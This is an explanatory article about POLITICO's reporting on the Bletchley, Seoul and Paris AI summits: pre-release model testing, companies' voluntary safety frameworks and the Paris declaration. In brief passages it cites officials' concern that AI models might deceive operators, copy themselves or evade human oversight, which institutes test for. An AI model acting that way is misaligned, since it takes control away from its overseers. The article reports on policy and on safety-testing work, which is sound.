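# POLITICO's coverage of the Seoul and Paris AI summits and the shift from safety

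## POLITICO, the first AI safety summit and the promise of model testing

Governments have held a series of international summits on artificial intelligence since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park. Seoul followed in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. The news organisation POLITICO and its European edition covered the Seoul and Paris summits, and said that governments had stopped putting AI safety first. This implies that they had once done so, most obviously at Bletchley Park. The British government also announced an agreement there on testing AI models, and people were still arguing about its terms six months later.

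In the context of the summits, AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. The participants worried mainly about catastrophic misuse, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, and about humans losing control of the systems. Officials have often used the term more loosely. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper of its AI testing body, also includes psychological, social and economic harm in its definition. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the set of models changes with each major release.

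### The newsroom and its readers

Robert Allbritton, a media executive, founded POLITICO in 2007 to cover American politics from just outside Washington. The European edition launched in Brussels in April 2015 as a joint venture with the German publisher Axel Springer. In 2021, Axel Springer agreed to buy the whole company for about $1 billion. By January 2024, POLITICO employed about 1,100 people, roughly a third of them in Europe, where it has offices in Brussels, London and Paris. Pieter Haeck, Tom Bristow and Océane Herrero covered the Paris summit for the European edition.

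POLITICO delivers much of its output as newsletters. Brussels Playbook and London Playbook go out each morning to people in and around government, and Digital Future Daily covers technology policy from the United States. POLITICO Pro separately sells specialist newsletters to officials, lobbyists and companies; in 2018 a European subscription started at €7,000 a year. For example, POLITICO's *Rishi bides his time on AI* (2024), an issue sent to subscribers that February, reported that officials from the science ministry and the Home Office would attend an open-source software conference in "listening mode", and that an opposition MP would speak there at 9:15 a.m. It also linked to the AI Safety Institute's latest progress report. Such readers have a practical interest in whether a company has handed over a model for testing, and POLITICO had the Whitehall contacts to pursue the question.

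### Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, convened the summit on 1 and 2 November 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. Rappler reported that around 100 politicians, academics and technology executives attended, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Some of Sunak's MPs had criticised the invitation to China. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended and signed the summit's declaration, as did representatives of 27 other countries and the European Union.

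In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, the signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They attributed this danger to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control", where a system does not do what its makers intend. They were most concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They considered the matter urgent because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict. The declaration does not use the words "existential" or "extinction".

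The declaration covered more than catastrophic risk. The same governments agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and they listed bias, privacy and misleading content among the problems to address. On the eve of the summit, Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, told industry figures at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing out on AI's opportunities. TIME's *U.K.'s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) reported her remark and noted that officials had not even tried to agree on enforceable rules. This mixture of priorities is relevant to any comparison of Seoul or Paris with Bletchley.

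The most concrete product of the two days was the AI Safety Institute, which the government built out of the Frontier AI Taskforce with an initial £100 million. In the institute's founding paper, the government argued that companies did most of the testing of their own advanced models, and that outsiders could not verify the results. It added that only governments could test for some national security risks, because the tests require secret knowledge, and that ministers would struggle to write good rules for a technology they understood less well than the companies did. The institute would examine whether models could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, how they affected society, and how easily users could break their safeguards. It would also examine whether models had abilities that might lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving their operators or copying themselves.

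The institute had little power. It was not a regulator, would not certify any model as safe and took no responsibility for decisions to release one. It also had no legal right to see a model, so it depended on what the companies chose to share.

### What the companies promised in 2023

The first public promise came before the summit. On 12 June, Sunak (2023) announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". POLITICO reported the same day that the three companies "have agreed to open up their AI models" to the British government, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI, DeepMind Will Open Up Models To UK Government*.

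That is a fair summary of what Sunak wanted people to hear, but it is broader than what he said. A company could keep a promise of "early or priority" access by giving officials favourable access to a model already on sale. Engadget's *Google, OpenAI will share AI models with the UK government* noted that it was unclear what the firms would hand over.

On 2 November Sunak went further in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), describing a "landmark agreement" under which like-minded governments and AI companies would jointly test new models for safety "before they are released". He also welcomed that the companies present had agreed to "deepen the privileged access" Britain already had. The UK government's press release that afternoon, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), is slightly weaker, describing a plan that involves testing before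 and after deployment, with "a role for governments".

The agreement itself is even weaker and does not commit any company to give any government an unreleased model. It is a chair's statement, published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), and it covers ten countries, the European Union and ten named companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. China took no part. The participants "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, and agreed that tests for dangerous capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed".

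In the statement, governments accepted a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". That wording made models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta primarily the US government's responsibility. The developer that most clearly fell to the British government was Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Britain could cite another clause, which preserves governments' right to protect their citizens wherever a model is in use, but that clause gives it no claim on a model before its release.

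The companies' statements were warm and vague. In the UK government's press release *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* (2023), Altman looked forward to "working with the Institute", Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei to "partnering closely", and Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, to helping develop "effective and workable benchmarks". None of them mentioned handing over a model before launch. But all three contributed these statements to a press release that said the institute would test new models "before and after they are released".

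Reporters mostly took the stronger reading, though some noticed the gap. The headline of Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) presents the matter as settled. The article quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, who took part in the summit and praised the testing commitments while warning about corporate power. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) said it was unclear whether the deal was voluntary or binding. TIME called the deal "light on details". It said Sunak had not explained how the deal differed from June's pledge, or whether governments would receive the models themselves or only be able to query them through an interface. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, thought the testing deal might have more substance than the declaration once the details were supplied.

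The founding paper, which the government last updated in January 2024, said that the leading companies had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access and that "we will seek" the same for the institute. This wording suggests that the companies had not already agreed to it in November.

### POLITICO's report of spring 2024

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies would sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises on severe risks. Shortly before the summit, POLITICO cited four unnamed people close to the matter in reporting that OpenAI and Meta were about to release their next models and that neither had given the institute access to test them before release. Anthropic had not let the institute test its latest models before releasing them in March either. Its co-founder Jack Clark told POLITICO that the company was working with the institute on how to do such tests, and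 added, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

Clegg objected on principle, telling POLITICO at an event in London that AI companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction" and that Meta's main relationship was with the American AI Safety Institute. His position was quite close to the division of labour in the chair's statement, though it sounded like a retreat because he had publicly welcomed the British institute five months earlier. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, summarised POLITICO's article in its newsletter and reported two more worries from the companies, that testing might leak trade secrets and that it might delay launches.

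Google DeepMind was the only one of the four to have given the institute access before release. This fits an early 2024 Financial Times report, as summarized in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, that the institute had access to Google's unreleased Gemini Ultra. According to the same summary, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to explain how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk. So part of the delay may have come from the British side, which was asking for models before it had settled the testing procedure.

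POLITICO's four unnamed sources could establish only that two companies had not opened two forthcoming models for testing by a certain date. This did not show that the companies would never do so, since neither model was out yet, or that either company had broken its word. The Center for AI Safety went further than the reporting, writing that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had "all failed to share their models". It took this as a sign that nobody should trust AI companies to keep safety promises that cost them money.

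### Had anyone promised?

Readers of that newsletter objected almost immediately. One suspected that POLITICO had imagined the promise, or that it had been exaggerated as it was repeated. Another checked Sunak's speech and the press release and concluded that the companies had probably made some verbal or handshake agreement and violated its spirit, but not any specific written commitment. A third thought the "agreement" was only the chair's statement, so there was nothing to violate. The newsletter's writer then rewrote the opening paragraph to describe the evidence more carefully.

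The argument was partly about why the companies, if they had promised nothing, did not say so when POLITICO asked. Clark called the tests difficult and Clegg called them duplicative, but neither is known to have denied the commitment. However, a company negotiating with the institute had good reason not to contradict a serving prime minister in print. Some people in AI policy recalled hearing from institute staff that firm commitments existed. Others relayed private claims from people inside the institute and one of the companies that POLITICO's story was badly wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early. These accounts are all hearsay, and secrecy about unreleased models makes them hard to check.

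The sceptics are right that no published text binds a company to pre-release access. The case against Meta is especially weak, because Meta was not part of the June pledge and signed up only to November's softer language. The case against OpenAI and Anthropic is stronger, because Sunak had named them in June and they never publicly corrected him. But the larger share of the blame probably belongs to the British government, which announced a statement of shared aims as a deal. In 2024 the institute, UK AISI, gave a more modest account than Sunak had, writing that the companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". A TIME profile of Matt Clifford, who negotiated for Britain at the summit, still makes the stronger claim that nine companies agreed to share their models for testing before deployment.

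### Access since then

The institute has since obtained much of what POLITICO found missing, though it still has no law behind it. Officials told MLex, a regulatory news service, that the institute tested 16 models in its first year, including one from OpenAI. In 2025 it had extensive access to OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent before their release, including versions the public never saw, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. By February 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before launch.

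That spring Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release. The think tank CEPA reported that the institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, was the only body outside the United States with access to assess the model, and that it published its findings within a week. The work had also become more demanding. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The attack would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours, but models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster.

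Sunak told the columnist Parmy Olson in November 2025 that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate," because companies such as OpenAI were working well with the testers in London. Olson (2025), in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule*, saw this as a considerable softening. One weakness of the voluntary system is that Meta is not among the developers that MLex lists as sharing models with British and American testers. Those developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the same three that Sunak named in June 2023. Campaigners now also doubt Google DeepMind, the one company that had cooperated in 2024, because they think its new way of releasing models lets it sidestep its commitments.

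## The Seoul summit and the companies' safety commitments

Britain and South Korea held the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, while the argument over what the companies had promised was still going on. On the first day, Sunak and South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, chaired a video session of national leaders. On the second, Donelan and the Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, chaired an in-person meeting of ministers. A separate conference, the AI Global Forum, ran at the same time and place with mostly the same participants, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS.

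The Bletchley meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit", but the hosts left "safety" out of the Seoul summit's name. The UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists safety as one of three priorities, alongside innovation and inclusivity, which meant sharing AI's benefits fairly. Looking back from Paris in February 2025, POLITICO described Seoul as "sharply focused on safety and fairness". This description leaves out innovation, which was on the leaders' agenda for the first day, and so makes the change of tone in Paris look more abrupt.

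POLITICO's May 2024 reports on the Seoul summit are hard to trace. Transformer, a weekly newsletter on AI policy, cited three POLITICO stories in its roundup of the summit week. They covered a British contractor's AI safety work, companies' lobbying language and Washington's coming fight with Silicon Valley. *AI Seoul Summit achieves safety commitments*, an edition of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's daily digest, relied on the Associated Press for the summit and cited POLITICO only for Derek Robertson's article on Altman's quarrel with the actress Scarlett Johansson. Both publications select what interests their readers, so this is weak evidence of how much POLITICO wrote about the summit.

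### What the companies signed

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the opening day. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. By 7 February 2025, the British government had added 01.AI and MiniMax from China, and Magic and NVIDIA from the United States, bringing the total to twenty, according to the update log of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

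AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the full text, which has eight numbered paragraphs under three "outcomes". The first requires companies to identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. The second requires them to be accountable for doing so, mainly by assigning roles and resources inside the company. The third requires them to be "appropriately transparent" to outsiders, including governments. Only one duty has a deadline. Before the Paris summit, each company had to publish a safety framework explaining how it would find, measure and limit severe risks.

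The signatories also affirmed existing good practices. These include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and guarding against theft of unreleased models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system.

The companies conceded very little on testing by governments, the subject of the dispute after Bletchley. The clause on risk assessments says they "should" take account of outside evaluations "as appropriate", and the only governments it mentions are the companies' own. This wording suited Clegg, who had said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. It gave the British institute no new grounds for testing American models.

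### When a model nears a threshold

The central idea is a threshold, a level at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes one of Anthropic's thresholds from 2025. A model would reach it if it could give significant help to people with a basic technical education in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Suppose a signatory with such a threshold is training a model that may soon reach it.

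The company must assess the model before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate", so it may discover a problem after the model has been built. It then compares the results with a threshold that it set itself, though home governments and other "trusted actors" should have a say in the thresholds, again as appropriate. The company must also monitor how close the model is to the threshold, but no particular distance triggers any action. The text does not define "severe", list the dangers a framework must cover or give any figures.

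The company then applies mitigations, such as changing how the model behaves or securing its weights. It may continue to develop and deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. A model that could help to make a weapon can therefore still be sold if its developer trusts the safeguards. If no mitigation is good enough, the company promises that "in the extreme" it will not develop or deploy the model at all. The British government put this promise near the top of its press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. The promise is strong on paper, but the company runs the tests, chooses the threshold and judges whether the mitigations work, and the text gives no outsider the power to overrule it.

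Other clauses give the companies further leeway. The commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company somewhat behind its rivals could argue that they don't cover its models. Companies must explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing their risks, so a company could comply by saying that nobody is. Finally, the companies' approaches to all eight paragraphs, including the promise to halt in the fourth, "may evolve", as long as they publish the changes and their reasons.

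### What the governments signed

The governments produced three documents of their own. The first was the Seoul Declaration, agreed by the leaders of the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the European Union. Its text is in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders supported safety, innovation and inclusivity together, and their wording on the companies was unenthusiastic. In the version published by the UK government, they "note" the Frontier AI Safety Commitments but, in the next paragraph, "welcome" their own plan for cooperation between safety institutes.

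That plan is in the annex, which the UK government published as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The same ten countries and the EU agreed to it, and they intended to build an international network of such institutes. According to Transformer, the institutes might share information about models, monitor harms and incidents, and create tests together.

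The ministers' document, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), is the most explicit about danger. The group grew to 27 countries and the EU, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The ministers agreed that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The Bletchley Declaration is less specific, and the companies' text leaves the choice of risks open. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes*, the governments also aimed to develop proposals for shared risk thresholds before the Paris summit. They described this as an "ambition", and no government promised to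 impose a threshold.

China signed none of the three documents. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, contrasts this with the earlier Bletchley summit and the later Paris one, where China did sign. China's absence from the Declaration means little, because only ten countries signed it, far fewer than at Bletchley. Its decision not to sign the Ministerial Statement is more significant, since Chinese officials came to Seoul and joined that day's safety discussions. Zhipu AI's signature on the companies' text was therefore the main Chinese commitment from the summit.

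### Who kept the promise

Before the Seoul summit, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had the kind of safety framework that the commitments required. Two days before the Paris summit opened, METR listed eight of the original sixteen signatories as having published policies: those three, plus Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged the results more harshly, finding that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The ten included Meta and xAI, though both had published something. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The grades depend on one group's reading of a loosely worded text, but the finding that several companies had published nothing does not.

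By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose document was about AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that had not met the commitment, including all three Chinese ones. However, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) describes a separate set of voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese developers, which includes setting "realistic safety risk baselines".

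Some of the published frameworks omit parts of what the companies agreed to in Seoul. METR's comparison of the twelve found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Only six companies' frameworks include both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Fewer than a third of the signatories had therefore included both halves of the "in the extreme" promise in their own policies.

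*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI, examined the same twelve documents in much more detail. It scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. The scores cover only what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than that.

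In the Seoul commitments, the companies had agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Yet every company scored below 25% on defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk it would accept. The definitions relied heavily on words such as "severe" and "acceptable". The median score was 6% on measures against loss of control, one of the two dangers that the ministers had singled out.

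### Changing the promise

Companies have also rewritten their frameworks, which the Seoul text allows if they explain why. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions of xAI's framework and found that xAI had often changed "would" to "may" and had dropped a commitment to let outsiders test its safeguards. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework dropped a numerical benchmark for models that speed up AI research. It also allowed the company to justify a release by arguing that its model added only marginal risk compared with competitors' models. The researchers found no clear justification for these changes. If they are right, both companies fell short of one of the few easily checked procedural duties in the commitments.

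Under its original policy, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with a third version, which drops the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do. The company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. The reaction was often bitter. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

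Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul commitment depends on which clause takes priority. Anthropic published its reasons at length, as the clause on evolving approaches requires, and that clause covers the paragraph containing the promise to halt. But the promise is also a separate commitment, and Anthropic did not withdraw its signature when it changed its policy. The more natural reading is that Anthropic broke the promise, because a promise for extreme circumstances means little if a company can revise it when they arrive. However, the wording supports either reading, and no body exists to decide between them. Anthropic has since issued at least four further revisions, up to version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

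### The case for voluntary promises

In Seoul, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, accused large technology companies of distracting governments from existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly irreversible catastrophe, to delay real regulation. He compared their lobbying to the tobacco industry's. The Midas Project later warned that companies were "profiting from the reputational benefits of safety promises" without keeping them. Companies' record on earlier promises, made to the White House in 2023, partly supports the critics. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scored companies on their public conduct. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%.

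Few supporters of the Seoul commitments thought they were enough on their own. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed them in the UK government's announcement but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, saw them as a foundation for domestic law. Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto valued their flexibility because rules written in 2024 might soon have become outdated. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

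Garfinkel was right about that. The companies had publicly agreed to publish something, so METR, the Midas Project and SaferAI could all compare their policies and name the companies that broke the agreement. The number of frameworks also rose from three to twelve, although nobody can say how many would have appeared without the agreement.

Hendrycks's prediction has held up best. California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act now build on the companies' frameworks. Under the Californian law, a large developer must publish a framework and comply with it, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act must give theirs to the EU's AI Office. These duties seem to have had an effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had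 published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, though it judged that the documents still "have weak teeth". The Californian law does not entirely fix this, because each company writes the framework it will be judged against and can make violations less likely by promising less or using vaguer terms.

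## The Paris declaration, Vance's speech and the two refusals

The safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due by the next summit, which France and India chaired in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The French hosts called it the AI Action Summit and widened the agenda. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), a note to member states, lists five topics: AI for public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Severe risks from frontier models were no longer the reason for meeting, though they could come up under trust or governance.

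### The foundation and the "extra burden"

Before the summit, POLITICO obtained slides about an "AI Foundation" that the organisers hoped to set up with money from governments, companies and philanthropies. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, its main projects would include linguistic diversity, "trust and safety tooling" and a "global media trust" through which news organisations could negotiate collectively with AI companies. In the technology industry, "trust and safety" usually means dealing with abuse and harmful content, so the phrase doesn't indicate that the foundation would work on catastrophic risk.

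POLITICO had been right about who would fund the foundation. On the opening day, France, Google, Salesforce and several philanthropies backed a $400 million foundation to support public interest AI, as Kahn reported in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025). The new foundation, named Current AI, also listed the MacArthur and Ford foundations among its core partners in its launch announcement (Current AI, 2025).

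POLITICO's European edition also described how the French government's aims changed in the weeks before the summit, in an article that survives as a repost, Kritik Bakış's *The 15 days that upended Macron’s vision for European AI* (2025). On 21 January Donald Trump announced Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure. Within days the Chinese startup DeepSeek reported that it had built a leading chatbot at a fraction of its rivals' costs. President Emmanuel Macron had first presented the summit as a chance to make AI more accessible, but French officials now wanted it to promote European companies, and one European official called it "a Cannes festival" for startups. People in Paris speculated that Macron would call for a pause in regulation, just as the AI Act was starting to apply.

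Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told POLITICO on the first evening that the AI Act should not create "any extra burden" for technology companies, but that there was a fine balance between investing in AI and regulating it. POLITICO included the interview in "The new AI world order emerges in Paris", an issue of Digital Future Daily that an anonymous blog reposted, and presented her remarks as a search for middle ground. She did not promise to change the law, but nine months later Kroet (2025) reported in *EU tech chief eyes AI Act amendments to create legal certainty* that the Commission was planning "targeted amendments" that would probably ease the burden on AI companies.

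### From leaked draft to final text

The hosts wanted as many governments as possible to sign a declaration, the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. In an early draft that MLex obtained, governments committed to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary promises from Bletchley and Seoul. In the final version they wrote only, "we note the voluntary commitments launched there". Hersey (2025) compared the two versions in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, and added that the drafters had also removed a mention of the work of the international network of AI safety institutes.

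They had weakened the sentence by 30 January. Transformer published a draft from that date, and the draft's sentence on the commitments is the same as the final one. Hersey does not name the government that asked for the change or date the earlier draft, so the change could have come before or after Trump took office on 20 January.

In diplomacy, to "note" something is a very weak form of recognition, which eTrade for all placed "just short of ignoring". The leaders in Seoul had also only "noted" the companies' commitments, on the day the companies made them, so the draft's wording was no weaker. The loss of monitoring mattered more, because the companies' frameworks were now due and several companies had published nothing. Transformer pointed out that the draft also omitted the shared risk thresholds that governments had hoped to propose before Paris.

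After January, the text hardly changed. The Commission gave EU member states a "final version" on 4 February, and they had all approved it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The 7 February copy in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) differs from both the leak and the final text in one sentence on governance and a few details. Yet shortly before the summit, an aide to Macron told POLITICO that China and the United States were still wrangling over the language. If so, neither secured many changes. The aide said that the declaration would still show "a collective effort" if some countries did not sign.

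The Americans had reportedly made it a condition that the text not refer to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the AI researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, cites a report in The Times for this. Torchio (2025), in *The Paris Summit*, gave the same list without a source. French Tech Journal had also mentioned reports that American representatives wanted to avoid mentioning the environment. These accounts may share an origin, so they do not count as three separate confirmations.

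The final text meets only the condition on existential risk, and this is weak evidence of American influence. The January draft did not mention existential risk, and the Bletchley Declaration had not used the term. The French organisers also had their own reasons to leave it out. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. On the environment and the United Nations, the drafters did the opposite of what the Americans reportedly wanted. They kept a passage on AI's energy use. In early February, Hersey (2025) found in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show* that the latest drafts gave prominence to UN bodies.

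### What the signatories agreed

The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the final text with a list of signatories. The signatories set six priorities: wider access to AI, trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good effects on work, sustainability, and international cooperation on governance. They listed "safe" and "secure" among seven adjectives in the priority on trustworthy AI.

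Much of the rest of the declaration records things that participants had already done or thought worth doing. Some had launched a platform and incubator for public interest AI. Participants had discussed AI and energy, and welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. They recognised the need to learn more about AI's effects on jobs through a network of observatories. They reaffirmed an earlier UN commitment to start a global dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel.

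In the declaration's paragraph on safety, the signatories agreed that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety" and praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Their only specific promises there were to "keep addressing" risks to information integrity and to continue work on transparency. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The declaration is not binding and sets no deadlines.

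Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that the January draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" but wanted stronger action against systemic risks. In *Seven recommendations for Paris AI Declaration to turn into action*, Reporters Without Borders welcomed the reference to information integrity but found no practical steps to support it.

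The Canadian list has 60 signatories: 58 states, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Times' report, *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, gave 61 countries, and Reporters Without Borders gave 62 signatories. Macron's office had said that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit, which may explain some of the difference. China signed, after staying out of all three government documents in Seoul. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had signed at Bletchley but are missing from the list, as are Britain and the United States. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that several Bletchley participants had refused, but a country's absence from the list does not prove that it refused.

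### Vance's argument

JD Vance, the American vice president, spoke on the morning of 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about safety, which he described as the title of an earlier conference. He compared AI to the steam engine, said that people who meet to discuss a new technology are often too averse to risk, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He mostly ignored the dangers discussed at Bletchley and did not try to show that they were unreal.

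Vance then argued that regulation helps companies that already dominate the market. When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He named no company that had done this. In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, thezvi replied that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had opposed all the relevant regulations, in public and in private. The claim about private opposition is hard to check, but Meta's complaint about "jumping through hoops" for different governments fits thezvi's account better than Vance's.

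Vance had better evidence in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. He said that smaller firms face heavy compliance costs under it and that some block European users. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers, so a broad law can indeed protect them from competition. This is much less true of safety rules for frontier AI. The Seoul commitments, for example, cover only models at least as capable as the best existing ones, and very few startups can afford to build such models.

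Vance warned other governments that the administration was "troubled by reports" that some of them were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that America "cannot and will not accept that". heise online's *AI summit in Paris* reported that he also sharply criticised the AI Act, but the European laws he named were the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. He objected to the Digital Services Act over misinformation and free speech. Much of his attack on European regulation therefore had little to do with AI safety in the Bletchley sense.

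Vance also made promises to small developers and workers. He said the administration would not "snuff out the startups and the grad students" and that its laws would treat "big tech" and "little tech" equally. He said that AI would "never replace human beings" but would make them more productive, which he expected to raise wages. He promised American workers a role in major federal policy decisions and said that schools would teach students to use AI tools. He did not explain what the government would do if companies did replace workers.

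Vance came closest to the concerns of Bletchley when he discussed hostile states. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse", and to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". So he accepted that some AI capabilities are dangerous, at least in the wrong hands, but he proposed no safeguards for American developers.

Digital Future Daily quoted most of the main lines of Vance's speech, including that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". It reported that he mentioned AI safety only to disparage it, and the transcript supports this. But it left out the passage on adversaries, which made him seem less concerned about misuse than he was.

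### The reactions POLITICO recorded

Chloe Autio, who runs an AI policy consultancy and attended the summit, told POLITICO that Vance's speech "was a lot more balanced than what some people were expecting". POLITICO linked her surprise to his comments on workers and competition. She was comparing the speech with low expectations, and she did not say that he had balanced opportunity against safety.

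Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology and sat on the summit's steering committee, was much less pleased, calling it "stunning" that the Americans had left the promotion of safe and reliable AI to the Chinese. The day before, China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, had offered to work with other countries to "safeguard security" and share achievements in AI. The offer, which POLITICO reported from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, included no specific commitments.

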